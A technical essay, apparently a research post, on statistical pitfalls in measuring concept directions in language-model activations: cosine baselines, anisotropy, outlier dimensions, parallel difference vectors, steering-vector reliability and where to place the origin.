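If the covariance of word vectors reveals a meaningful geometry, whitening might make concept vectors easier to transfer between languages. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this in 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened each language's space using its own word vectors, found the rotation that best aligned the two spaces, and used it to transfer concept vectors. They measured the cosine between each transferred vector and the one estimated directly in the target language.

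The control kept the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix but replaced its eigenvectors with random directions. This preserves how unequal the variances are, but not which directions have high variance. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening had a win rate of 50.3% against a plain rotation, and randomized whitening had a win rate of 51.0%. Each raised the cosine by only about 0.001 on average. The real directions therefore gave no advantage over random ones, and neither kind of whitening noticeably helped.

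This is good evidence against this transfer method, but weaker evidence against the causal inner product. Acharya and colleagues did not center the word vectors before calculating their matrix, so its leading direction may partly reflect the vectors' nonzero mean. They also appear to have applied the inverse of the correct transformation to the concept vectors. They describe extracting these vectors from final-layer activations, which should be multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ under Park and colleagues' theory, but their transfer formula uses $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the correct transformation for word vectors.

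Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. In most of the 17 models, concept vectors from activations lay disproportionately in directions along which word vectors vary little. In the four models where they made the comparison, differences between the word vectors themselves tended toward high-variance directions. In the theory, the displacement for a concept is $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, which divides each component of the word direction by the variance along it. That alone would shift the displacement toward low-variance directions, without the rotation during processing that Acharya and colleagues suggest.

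### Cosines against a measured baseline

Some recent studies report a baseline next to their cosines. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For concepts such as happy versus sad, it compares the direction of a steering vector computed from pairs of sentences with that of one computed from pairs of images.

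In the middle layers of one of these models, UniAR, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if both came from text or both from images, and 0.65 if one came from each. Zeng and colleagues therefore scaled the activations to length 1 and subtracted the overall mean before comparing them. After this correction, the gap between happy images and happy sentences was still, on average, over ten times as large as the gap between happy and sad images, so text and images occupy separate regions. The steering vectors needed no centering because they were already differences.

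For five of the eight concepts, the text and image vectors had cosines between 0.14 and 0.60, against a baseline of ±0.03 for random directions. For the other three (size, distance, and left versus right), they were around zero. Even 0.14 looks substantial against that baseline, though it would be meaningless between raw activations in this model.

How substantial these cosines are depends on how the random directions were distributed. A range of ±0.03 is about two standard deviations for isotropic directions in roughly 4,000 dimensions, so this baseline apparently doesn't account for unequal variance across directions. If the differences between activations had a participation ratio of 50, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the weakest of the five results would be unremarkable, though 0.60 would still stand out. Comparing the text vector for one concept with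 the image vector for an unrelated concept gives a stricter baseline, because both vectors come from the same anisotropic spaces as the real pair.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, used a baseline that accounts for anisotropy. They studied search models that represent each passage as a vector, and subtracted the vector of a human-written passage from that of an LLM-generated passage with the same meaning. To see whether these differences share a direction, they first compared the cosines with the range for random vectors in 768 dimensions, where three standard deviations are about 0.11. They call this range an idealized reference because the search models' vectors can be anisotropic.

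They therefore also flipped the sign of each difference at random and recalculated the cosines. Flipping a vector's sign changes neither its length nor the line it lies on, and $(-x)(-x)^\top = xx^\top$, so the flipped differences are just as unevenly distributed around zero as the originals but no longer share a consistent direction. The results still supported a shared direction in the original differences. This rules out unequal variance as the whole explanation, but any consistent difference between the two kinds of passage, such as fluency, would produce the same result.

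Even with a sound baseline, a near-zero cosine between two concept vectors doesn't show that they have different effects. In Emu3.5, another model Zeng and colleagues tested, the text and image vectors were nearly orthogonal for every concept except color. Yet the text vectors steered images slightly better on average than the image vectors did, partly because the image vectors worked poorly. Two vectors can share a small component that produces the effect while most of their length lies in unrelated directions. If the shared component accounts for a tenth of each vector's squared length and the remaining parts are orthogonal to each other, the cosine is 0.1.

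## Do difference vectors escape the distortion?

Subtracting one activation from another removes what they share, including the mean offset, and keeps all their differences. If the two sides of each pair also differ consistently in something other than the concept, such as punctuation or topic, that difference will make the difference vectors parallel. The way researchers form the pairs and calculate the average can also make the vectors look parallel when they have nothing in common.

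### What subtraction removes

Subtracting one activation from another cancels the mean offset exactly, so centering the activations beforehand does not change the difference vector. Removing the offset is a real improvement in a model where the average cosine between random activations is 0.99. Subtraction does not remove unequal variance across directions, or the effect of any outlier dimension that varies from token to token.

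Massive activations cancel in a difference only if both sides contain them equally. Two activations from the first position of LLaMA2-7B both have a value near 2,600 in the same coordinate, so their difference there is small. If only one side comes from the first position, the difference is about 2,600. Averaging over all tokens of a text doesn't solve this, because the average then depends on the text's length. A single value of 2,600 adds 130 to the average over 20 tokens but only 100 to the average over 26, and this gap of 30 is far larger than the variation in ordinary coordinates.

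### When punctuation sets the direction

Suppose we read activations at the last token of honest and deceptive statements. Each activation has 999 ordinary coordinates, which vary independently with variance 1, and one outlier coordinate, which equals 100 at a full stop and 0 elsewhere. Honesty shifts the ordinary coordinates by a vector of length 5. We have accidentally ended every honest statement, but no deceptive one, with a full stop.

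The squared length of a typical difference is then $100^2$ from the full stop, $5^2$ from honesty and $2 \times 999$ from random variation, or 12,023 in total. Two differences have only the first two parts in common, so their average dot product is 10,025 and their cosine about 0.83. The table compares this with two variants:

| Full stops | Honesty shift | Average cosine | Without the outlier coordinate |
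|---|---|---|---|
| only after honest statements | 5 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| only after honest statements | none | 0.83 | 0 |
| equally often on each side | 5 | about 0 | 0.01 |

The first two rows are indistinguishable unless the outlier coordinate is removed. In the last row, half of the pairs have the full stop on the honest side and half on the deceptive side. Individual cosines are then about +0.83 or −0.83 and average out to roughly zero, so the outlier masks the concept instead of giving false evidence of it. The average of 100 such differences still has a cosine of 0.75 with the true honesty direction, because the full stops' contributions cancel, compared with only 0.05 in the unbalanced dataset.

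The example exaggerates, but real rogue dimensions also respond strongly to full stops, as Timkey and van Schijndel found.

### Agreement without a common direction

Two differences that share an item agree even if the items are unrelated, like the verb-form differences that both subtract the vector for "accept". The effect doesn't require orthogonal vectors. For any three vectors,

$$(a-b)\cdot(a-c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|a-b\|^2 + \|a-c\|^2 - \|b-c\|^2\right).$$

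If all three points are the same distance $D$ apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The right-hand side is then $D^2/2$, and the cosine between $a-b$ and $a-c$ is exactly 1/2, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Unrelated points in an isotropic, high-dimensional space are almost equally far apart, so the cosine between these differences is close to 1/2.

The same thing can happen when researchers compute vectors for two concepts by subtracting the mean of the same neutral texts from each concept's mean. If the three means are equally far apart, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5. The vectors aren't independent because the same mean is subtracted in both, so comparing their cosine with a baseline for independent directions would make it look like strong evidence that the concepts are related.

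A different kind of false agreement arises from comparing differences with their own average, to which each of them contributes. Let $o_1, \dots, o_N$ be the differences scaled to length 1, let $m$ be their average, and let $\bar c$ be the mean cosine over all pairs of them. The mean cosine between the differences and $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{o_i \cdot m}{\|m\|} = \frac{m \cdot m}{\|m\|} = \|m\| = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar c}\,,$$

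a formula that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derived in *Analogies minus analogy test*. It gives:

| Mean cosine between pairs of differences | Mean cosine with the average, 10 differences | 100 differences | 1,000 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

More data removes the $1/N$ term but not the square root. The square root is correct, because averaging cancels noise and reveals a weak common direction. But a reader who sees 0.24 may think the differences are far more parallel than 0.05 implies.

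### Word analogies

The best-studied claim of parallel differences concerns word vectors. The usual test is an analogy such as "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to what?", where the three given words have vectors $a$, $a^*$ and $b$. Researchers calculate $b + (a^* - a)$ and find the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. If that word is *screaming*, with vector $b^*$, they count it as evidence that $a^* - a$ and $b^* - b$ are parallel.

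The difference $a^* - a$ contains no mean offset, but adding $b$ brings it back, so both vectors in the final comparison include it. The larger problem is that $b^*$ may be close to $b$ anyway. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested this with a standard set of 14 analogy categories and three versions of word2vec, each trained with a different number of neighboring words as context.

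When the search could return any word, the answer in one of these spaces was $b$ itself in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. Standard practice excludes the three given words. Linzen kept that exclusion and compared the method with baselines that leave out part of the difference:

| Context on either side | Full method | Nearest word to $a^* + b$ | Nearest word to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
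| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The full method beat the baselines in every category, so the differences contain useful information. But the margin varied widely. For plurals in the five-word space, returning the nearest neighbor of $b$ was right 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction, to $b - (a^* - a)$, was right 45% of the time. The plural category therefore mostly tests whether a plural is close to its singular. The two-word space had the lowest overall score, but it provides the best evidence for consistent differences because its baselines are so weak.

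Linzen also reversed each analogy, asking for *scream* given *screaming*. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although reversal changes only the sign of the differences and so should not affect a test of parallelism. It dropped from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals and their countries. Many cities share a state, which explains some of the first drop, but capitals and countries pair one to one. Across categories, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the baseline that ignores $a$ and $a^*$. Accuracy thus depends heavily on how crowded the answer's neighborhood is.

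#### How parallel would the differences have to be?

Fournier and colleagues split the score of the correct answer into three terms. Write $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$. Then

$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a \cdot o_b + o_a \cdot b.$$

Only the middle term measures whether the differences are parallel. In word2vec, it was usually much smaller than the first term, which measures how similar $b$ and $b^*$ are.

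The decomposition also explains why the search so often returns $b$. For word vectors of length 1, $b^*$ scores higher than $b$ only if $o_a \cdot o_b$ exceeds $1 - b\cdot b^*$, which equals $\|o_b\|^2/2$. If the two differences are equally long, their cosine must therefore exceed 1/2. The average cosine in word2vec was below 0.3 for every broad type of relation that Fournier and colleagues tested. Differences can therefore be too far from parallel to pass the unrestricted test and still be more parallel than chance.

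#### Shuffled pairs

Fournier and colleagues directly measured the cosines between difference vectors. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations cover inflection (such as plurals), derivation (such as adding "un-"), encyclopedic knowledge (such as capitals) and lexical relations (such as synonyms).

Their offset concentration score is the mean cosine over all pairs of differences within a relation. A positive score doesn't show that the space encodes the relation. If country names occupy one region and capital names another, every vector from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing. They therefore shuffled the second words within each relation and calculated a pairing consistency score, the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between real differences is higher than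 one between shuffled differences. A score of 0.5 means that correct pairing has no effect.

| Word2vec | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, second words from a different type of relation | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
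| Concentration, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Pairing consistency, real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

Entirely random pairs had a concentration of 0.000. But for encyclopedic relations, replacing the first words with random ones made the differences slightly more parallel than those of the real pairs. The real pairs still had a pairing consistency of 0.559, a small effect. The evidence for inflectional relations is much stronger. The average-based measure would be especially misleading for lexical relations, because with 50 pairs a concentration of 0.031 becomes a mean cosine of 0.22 with the average difference.

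A simple model shows what shuffling tests. Let the two groups of words have means a distance $D$ apart, and let each group have total variance $V$ around its mean. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a word's deviation from its group mean and its partner's. The average cosines are then roughly

$$\text{shuffled: } \frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2V}, \qquad \text{real: } \frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2V(1-\rho)}.$$

Correct pairing helps only if what distinguishes France from other countries also distinguishes Paris from other capitals, so that subtraction removes it. The concentrations in the table would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.7 for inflection and 0.2 for encyclopedic relations.

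In this model, shuffling does not change $D$, so it cannot rule out that $D$ may have nothing to do with the relation of interest. Suppose the full-stop example has no honesty shift, the two statements in a pair concern the same subject, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Real pairs then have an average cosine of 0.91 and shuffled pairs 0.83. Pairing consistency would be close to 1, although the common direction represents only punctuation.

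Fournier and colleagues repeated the measurements on five other sets of word vectors, including the input token vectors of BERT and GPT-2. Pairing consistency for inflection ranged from 0.651 in GPT-2 to 0.924 in Numberbatch, a set trained with the help of a knowledge base. Numberbatch had higher pairing consistency than word2vec, but it solved only 36% of the inflection problems on the standard analogy test, while word2vec solved 69%. For encyclopedic relations, GPT-2 scored 0.513, barely above chance. A token's input vector is the same in every context, so these scores are weak evidence about differences between activations deeper in a transformer.

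### Do parallel differences predict successful steering?

Researchers can check a difference vector computed from activations by steering with it. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun used contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences between activations with and without a behavior and adds the average to the residual stream. He studied whether agreement among those differences predicts how well steering works.

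The experiments covered 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behavior and attitudes of AI assistants. For each question, Braun appended the answer that matches the behavior and then the one that doesn't, and recorded Llama-2-7B-Chat's layer 13 activation at the answer token each time. Averaging the difference between the two activations over 250 questions gave one steering vector per dataset. Braun judged each vector by how far it shifted the model toward the matching answer on 500 other questions.

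Steering worked on average but was unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report of the same experiments, found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Effects were larger and reversals fewer in datasets whose difference vectors had a higher mean cosine with their average.

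That mean cosine would be 0.06 even for 250 unrelated differences of equal length. But this baseline is the same for every dataset, so it can't explain why some datasets rank above others. The lengths of the differences, compared with the length of their mean vector, give a rough idea of how well they agree. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as the mean vector, and in the least steerable ones more than four times as long. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, the averaging formula gives pairwise cosines of about 0.25 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.06 for the least steerable.

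Even such weak agreement produces a stable steering vector. Braun found that for most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. A mean pairwise cosine of 0.06 between individual differences is enough to give 0.97. Part of this similarity arises because the 150 pairs are among the 500, which would give a cosine of 0.55 even if the differences were unrelated. A reproducible vector is therefore poor evidence that individual differences are parallel.

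#### Do these results control for outliers?

Both activations in a pair come from the same position after the same question, so a massive activation at the first token never enters the difference. But the thesis doesn't describe a test for outlier dimensions, such as recalculating the cosines without the largest coordinates, or a baseline of shuffled pairs. LLaMA2-7B has ten outlier dimensions, and the chat version may have different values in them at "A" and at "B". Because all 36 datasets use the same model and layer, an outlier would more easily distort the absolute cosines than the ranking. It could still affect the ranking if, for example, it separates "Yes" from "No" more strongly than "A" from "B", since some datasets use one format and some the other.

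The answer tokens are also shared items. If "B" were the matching answer in every question, each difference would contain the same step from "A" to "B", and the steering vector would partly push the model to answer "B". On test questions with the same imbalance, this would look like success. Balancing the letters removes the step from the average, but the step still lowers the cosines of individual differences, as the balanced full stops above do.

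Shared prompt material can easily create agreement between vectors. Braun also placed an instruction to show the behavior before one side of every pair and an instruction to avoid it before the other. With no answer appended, the two sides differ only in the instruction. Vectors from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. These vectors steered no more reliably than the others, even though agreement predicted steering success across datasets with one prompt format.

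Vectors from the seven prompt formats had similar effects, but their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun and colleagues note that the formats require different computations, since some activations come from the answer token and others from just before it. The vectors presumably reflect these differences as well as the behavior.

#### Separation and steering on other models

Braun tested a second predictor, the discriminability index $d'$, which is the distance between the two groups' mean activations divided by their typical standard deviation, both measured along the steering direction. Steering worked better in datasets with a high $d'$. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same index to choose a layer for steering across five behaviors and three newer models. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$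 achieved a median of 97% of the improvement available from trying all 22 candidate layers. In open-ended text, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the training activations.

The geometry of the training data is therefore useful for prediction beyond Llama 2, but it was much less useful for individual texts. An activation's position along the steering direction predicted success on single multiple-choice questions when the dataset had a high $d'$, but Hundia and colleagues found no consistent relationship in open-ended text. A high $d'$ also doesn't show what separates the groups. In the full-stop example, the outlier coordinate alone would perfectly separate honest from deceptive statements.

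*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with randomized ones. One control kept the training examples and the method but shuffled which side of the contrast each example belonged to. Real vectors shifted behavior on held-out data by 0.124 on average, and the shuffled ones by almost nothing. The paper also used random vectors of equal length to rule out the size of the change as the explanation. However, shuffling the labels destroys every consistent difference between the two sides, so this control can't show whether the effect came from the intended concept or from a confound that accompanied it.

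### Planting a nuisance

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the damage a nuisance does by deliberately adding one to the training data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

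They then calculated each concept's vector as the mean activation of its texts minus the average of all the concepts' means. In the skewed set, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so the topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. The benchmark score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

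| Vector from the skewed set | Cosine with the topic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| After projection onto a contrastive subspace | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| After removing the known topic direction | 0 | 0.583 |

Deleting the topic direction restored the score completely, so the concept was still present in the remaining 28% of the squared length. Xenos and colleagues propose the projection in the middle row for use when the nuisance is unknown. It needs no topic labels, and it keeps directions along which the target concept's texts lie far from the common center and other concepts' texts do not.

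This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the mix of topics and saw both the direction and the steering change. The experiment doesn't test outlier dimensions, since a topic is a property of the text, not a single extreme coordinate. It is unclear whether the projection would remove an outlier. A coordinate that varies equally in all concepts should cancel when the method subtracts the other concepts' spread from the target's. But if its variance is 10,000, an estimate of it from 100 texts is typically off by more than 1,000, which could outweigh every ordinary coordinate. The method also averages activations over all tokens of a prompt, so differences in prompt length can affect the vectors unless the average leaves out tokens with massive activations.

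### Controls for a claim of parallel differences

Shuffling the pairs shows how much of the agreement comes from the average positions of the two groups. If the cosines stay the same when each text is compared with another pair's partner, the evidence supports a difference between the groups rather than a consistent change from each text to its partner. Because a nuisance can pass this test, the dataset should also contain pairs in which the suspected nuisance is reversed. In the full-stop example, a pair with the full stop on the deceptive side has a cosine of −0.83 with the rest, which exposes the problem. For an outlier nobody has linked to a property of the text, recalculating the cosines without the largest coordinates serves the same purpose.

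Two differences being compared should have no word, text, instruction or answer token in common. Where some overlap is unavoidable, researchers can average only over pairs of differences that don't overlap. If two concepts are measured against neutral texts, using a separate set for each removes the agreement due to sampling noise. But if neutral texts as a group are shorter or plainer than both sets of concept texts, the two vectors will still share a displacement caused by that difference.

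Finally, each difference should be compared with the average of the others. For 100 unrelated differences, excluding the difference itself from the average lowers the expected cosine from 0.10 to 0. For 100 differences with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.05, it lowers the expected cosine only from 0.24 to 0.20, so the mean pairwise cosine is worth reporting too.

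## Where should the origin be placed?

The cosine between two points depends on the origin, the point from which we draw their vectors. Take the points (10, 1) and (10, −1), which could stand for a French and an English text of the same length. Their cosine is 0.98 if the origin is (0, 0), 0 if it is (9, 0), and −1 if it is (10, 0), while the distance between them is always 2. Software stores activations relative to the zero vector, so a study that doesn't mention an origin is using zero.

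### Which claims depend on the origin

Choosing a new origin $r$ means replacing every activation $h$ with $h - r$. Difference vectors don't change, because $r$ cancels. A linear probe with a bias term $c$ doesn't depend on the origin either, since

$$w \cdot h + c = w \cdot (h - r) + (c + w \cdot r).$$

With a new constant, the probe gives each text the same output as before. The equation also shows that all projections onto a fixed direction $w$ shift by the same amount, $w \cdot r$. Their order therefore stays the same, but different texts now have a projection of zero.

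Cosines can even change order, because they also divide by each activation's distance from the origin. Suppose a concept has the direction (0, 1), and texts A and B have the activations (12, 2) and (2, 1):

| Origin | Projection of A | Projection of B | Cosine of A | Cosine of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| (10, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

A has more of the concept when measured by projection, wherever the origin is placed, but the answer depends on the origin when measured by cosine. The results of a raw-cosine search like that of Scherbakov and colleagues therefore also depend on the origin.

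Tests that remove a concept also depend on the origin. To test whether a model uses a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers often replace $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which sets the projection onto $v$ to zero. If French texts have a projection of 5 and English texts have one of 3, neither language produces a projection of zero, so the unusual value alone could impair the model, as with zeroed massive activations. Replacing $h$ with $h - (v \cdot (h - r))\,v$, where $r$ is the dataset mean, instead sets every projection to 4 if the languages are equally common. This removes the same distinction between the languages but changes the activations much less.

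### Linear and affine readings of a concept

A linear reading represents a concept as a line or subspace through zero, and an affine reading allows one through any point. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, define an affine subspace as

$$\{\,Lq + b \;:\; q \in \mathbb{R}^k\,\},$$

where the $k$ columns of $L$ are orthogonal directions of length 1, $q$ contains the coordinates along them, and $b$ is the offset. Setting $b = 0$ gives a linear subspace. For example, the points (10, 1), (10, 2) and (10, 3) lie on a line, but not on a line through zero. An affine reading needs one dimension to describe them, and a linear reading needs two.

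The sparse sum $h \approx b + \sum_i x_i\,a_i$ is also affine. If a strength $x_i$ is zero whenever its concept is absent, then $b$ is the activation of a text with no concepts. The dataset mean, $b + \sum_i \mathbb{E}[x_i]\,a_i$, differs from $b$ because it includes the average strength of every concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in 90% of texts and 0 in the rest. Centering subtracts its average strength of 0.9, so zero now represents that average instead of the concept's absence. The centered strength is 0.1 where the concept is present and −0.9 where it is absent.

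### Four candidates

#### The zero vector

The architecture gives zero a special role. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) points to RMSNorm and the additive residual stream. RMSNorm's output depends on a vector's direction from zero but not its distance from zero, so (10, 1) and (20, 2) give the same output. Doubling the distance of (10, 1) from another point, such as (10, 0), gives (10, 2), which changes the output.

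This shows that the model discards an activation's distance from zero. It doesn't show that the model measures each concept's strength from zero, because any later unit can compare a projection with a nonzero threshold.

#### The dataset mean

The argument for placing the origin at the mean is that activations sit far from zero, so the component they share dominates their cosines. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures this by averaging the activations of each token type into a centroid. The mean of these centroids gets much longer with depth: its length rises from 35 to 379 in GPT-2, and in Gemma-2 it goes from 25 to 424. In GPT-2, the typical distance from a centroid to this mean is about 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer.

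If $\rho$ is this ratio, the average cosine is roughly $1/(1+\rho^2)$. This gives about 0.6 for GPT-2's early and middle layers and 0.9 for its last layer. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, where the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, it gives about 0.7. Two unrelated token types therefore look similar in both models when the cosine is measured from zero.

Angles between uncentered concept vectors have the same problem. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that angles between concepts from different clusters mostly reflected the global arrangement of the clusters. Centering reduced this effect and made relations between individual concepts easier to see.

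#### The mean of a comparison class

Researchers can place the origin at the mean activation of texts that lack the concept, such as English texts when the concept is French, instead of the mean of the whole dataset. Zero then represents a typical English text, which is closer to the absence of French than the dataset mean is. But if each concept has its own comparison texts, it also has its own origin, and cosines measured from different origins aren't directly comparable. Using the same comparison texts for several concepts gives them a shared origin but makes their vectors artificially similar.

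#### A fitted apex

The sparse-sum reading suggests a way to estimate $b$ from the data. If the strengths can't be negative, the activations form a cone, a set of rays and wedges that spread out from a tip at $b$. Suppose the activations for one concept lie on a horizontal ray that starts at (10, 0), and those for another lie on a vertical ray from the same point. The lines through the two rays cross at (10, 0), even if no activation lies there. The mean lies between the rays and moves if one concept becomes more common.

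Mackey and colleagues fit the apex of a cone to real activations. They first estimate the directions in which each activation can move while remaining plausible. These directions define a flat surface through each activation, and the apex is the point closest to all the surfaces in the least-squares sense. The method works only if the activations form a cone and the estimated directions are accurate.

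### What steering experiments show

Steering with the mean activation of some target texts also adds a second copy of the offset that all texts share. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of subtracting the mean activation of general training text first to remove this offset.

They computed vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in layer 29 of GPT-2 XL and found the tokens with the largest dot products with each vector. Without centering, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centering, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

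Researchers tried to trigger tasks in GPT-J-6B, such as naming a country's capital, by adding a vector computed from examples of the task. In layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centering and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. Centering didn't help in every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it would.

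These results are good evidence that a steering vector should be a difference, but weaker evidence that the dataset mean is the right origin for activations. The centered vector is a difference of two means, so it doesn't depend on the choice of origin.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) explains why a difference of means is a natural choice. The goal is an affine function that moves the activations of one class, such as toxic text, so that their mean equals the mean of another class, while changing the activations as little as possible in average squared distance. Once the means are equal, no linear classifier can tell the classes apart better than chance.

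The smallest edit, by average squared length, that moves the source class's mean $\mu_0$ to the target class's mean $\mu_1$ is to add $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ to every source activation. The average change has to be $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and the average squared length of a set of changes is at least the squared length of their average. The two are equal only if every activation changes by the same vector. This argument does not depend on where the origin is placed.

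For erasing a concept instead of steering toward it, Singh and colleagues restate an earlier result called LEACE. The linear erasure that changes activations least has the form

$$g(h) = \mu + W(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the dataset mean and $W$ a matrix that removes the concept. This does have a reference point, and it is the mean, because any other constant would shift the whole dataset for no benefit. It supports removing a direction about the mean rather than about zero, at least if squared distance is a fair measure of damage.

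Translation leaves the spread of each class unchanged, so Singh and colleagues also derived a function that matches the covariances of the two classes. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt from GPT-2 large and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score averaged 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with translation and 0.29 when the covariances were matched too. Perplexity rose from 24.7 without steering to 28.0 with translation and 30.7 with the second function. So toxic and non-toxic activations differ partly in spread, and no choice of origin can remove that difference.

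#### Subspaces with and without an offset

Appapogu and colleagues tested the affine reading more directly, using six concepts with many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They used several methods to estimate a subspace for each concept and then drew random points from it:

$$s = Lz + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

While the model answered an unrelated prompt, they replaced its activation $h$ with the blend $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha s$. A good subspace for animals should make the model mention animals, and different animals for different points. A language model judged the outputs for relevance, fluency and adherence to the prompt, and extracted the examples for a measure of diversity. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. These are the results for Gemma-3-1B:

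| Source of the random points | Offset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of affine subspace | concept mean | 1.54–1.59 |
| All directions equally | concept mean | 1.39 |
| One direction, a difference of means | zero | 1.04 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | zero | 0.99 |

When Appapogu and colleagues set the offset of the affine subspaces to zero, scores fell in all four models they tested. In Gemma-3-1B, the concept mean alone outperformed several methods that used preferred directions but no offset. The mean alone did much worse in the other three models, so the directions matter there too.

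The comparison also favors the offset for a reason that has little to do with geometry. With $b = 0$, the random points are centered on zero, so $s$ and $-s$ are equally likely, and half of the points along any direction lie on the side away from the concept. A linear subspace could contain every animal activation and still score badly, because most random points in it would be far from those activations.

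The concept mean also combines the offset common to all texts, which could make the blended activation more realistic, with the displacement specific to animals. Using the dataset mean as $b$ would separate the two, but Appapogu and colleagues leave other offsets to future work. Their results show that a concept has a location as well as directions, but not how much of that location is specific to the concept.

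### Comparing text with images

One origin may not suit all the data. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando et al., 2026) compares words with images inside Gemma 3 4B, which turns small patches of an image into vectors and processes them like tokens. The paper centers word activations by subtracting the mean over 100 varied words, and image patches by subtracting the mean patch vector of a plain grey image.

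They then measured the cosine similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" and 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of white noise. In early and late layers, each word was reliably more similar to its own fruit than to the other. But from about layer 15 to layer 22, both words were more similar to white noise than to any photographs. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, didn't have this anomaly.

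Even outside the middle layers, the absolute cosines fluctuated from layer to layer, sometimes fell below zero, and had different scales for the two words. A different neutral image would change them, so only comparisons made with the same baselines are informative.

Wybitul and colleagues also used the centered vectors to create images. They adjusted an image until its activation had a high cosine similarity to a word's activation, then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. When given the category as a hint, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals created from layer 1. In the middle layers, recognition collapsed for nearly every category that had worked in earlier layers.

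An unrelated model could recognize these images only if the cosine captured something about the concept. The experiment therefore supports using centered cosines between text and images, but it doesn't measure how much centering contributed.

### A direct comparison of origins

Mackey and colleagues compared zero, the dataset mean and a fitted apex as origins in LLaMA-3.2 3B. Their test uses the fact that in a cone with its apex at zero, making all the active concepts stronger or weaker produces another point in the cone. An activation therefore lies in its own tangent space, which is made up of the directions in which it can move without leaving the cone. On a circle around zero, an activation can move only at right angles to itself, so none of it lies in the tangent space.

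The share of an activation that lies in its tangent space should therefore indicate how much of it is linear, but only if the activation is measured from the right origin. If the apex is at $b$, then $h - b$ lies in the tangent space, not $h$. Likewise, a circle centered away from zero would look partly linear when measured from zero.

To estimate the tangent space, they calculated how small changes to the current token and the 15 before it would move the activation. They checked the method on a tiny network trained to add modulo 53 and copy a sparse vector at the same time. The network represented the addition with circles. Keeping only the tangent part of each activation preserved copying and reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the rest did the opposite.

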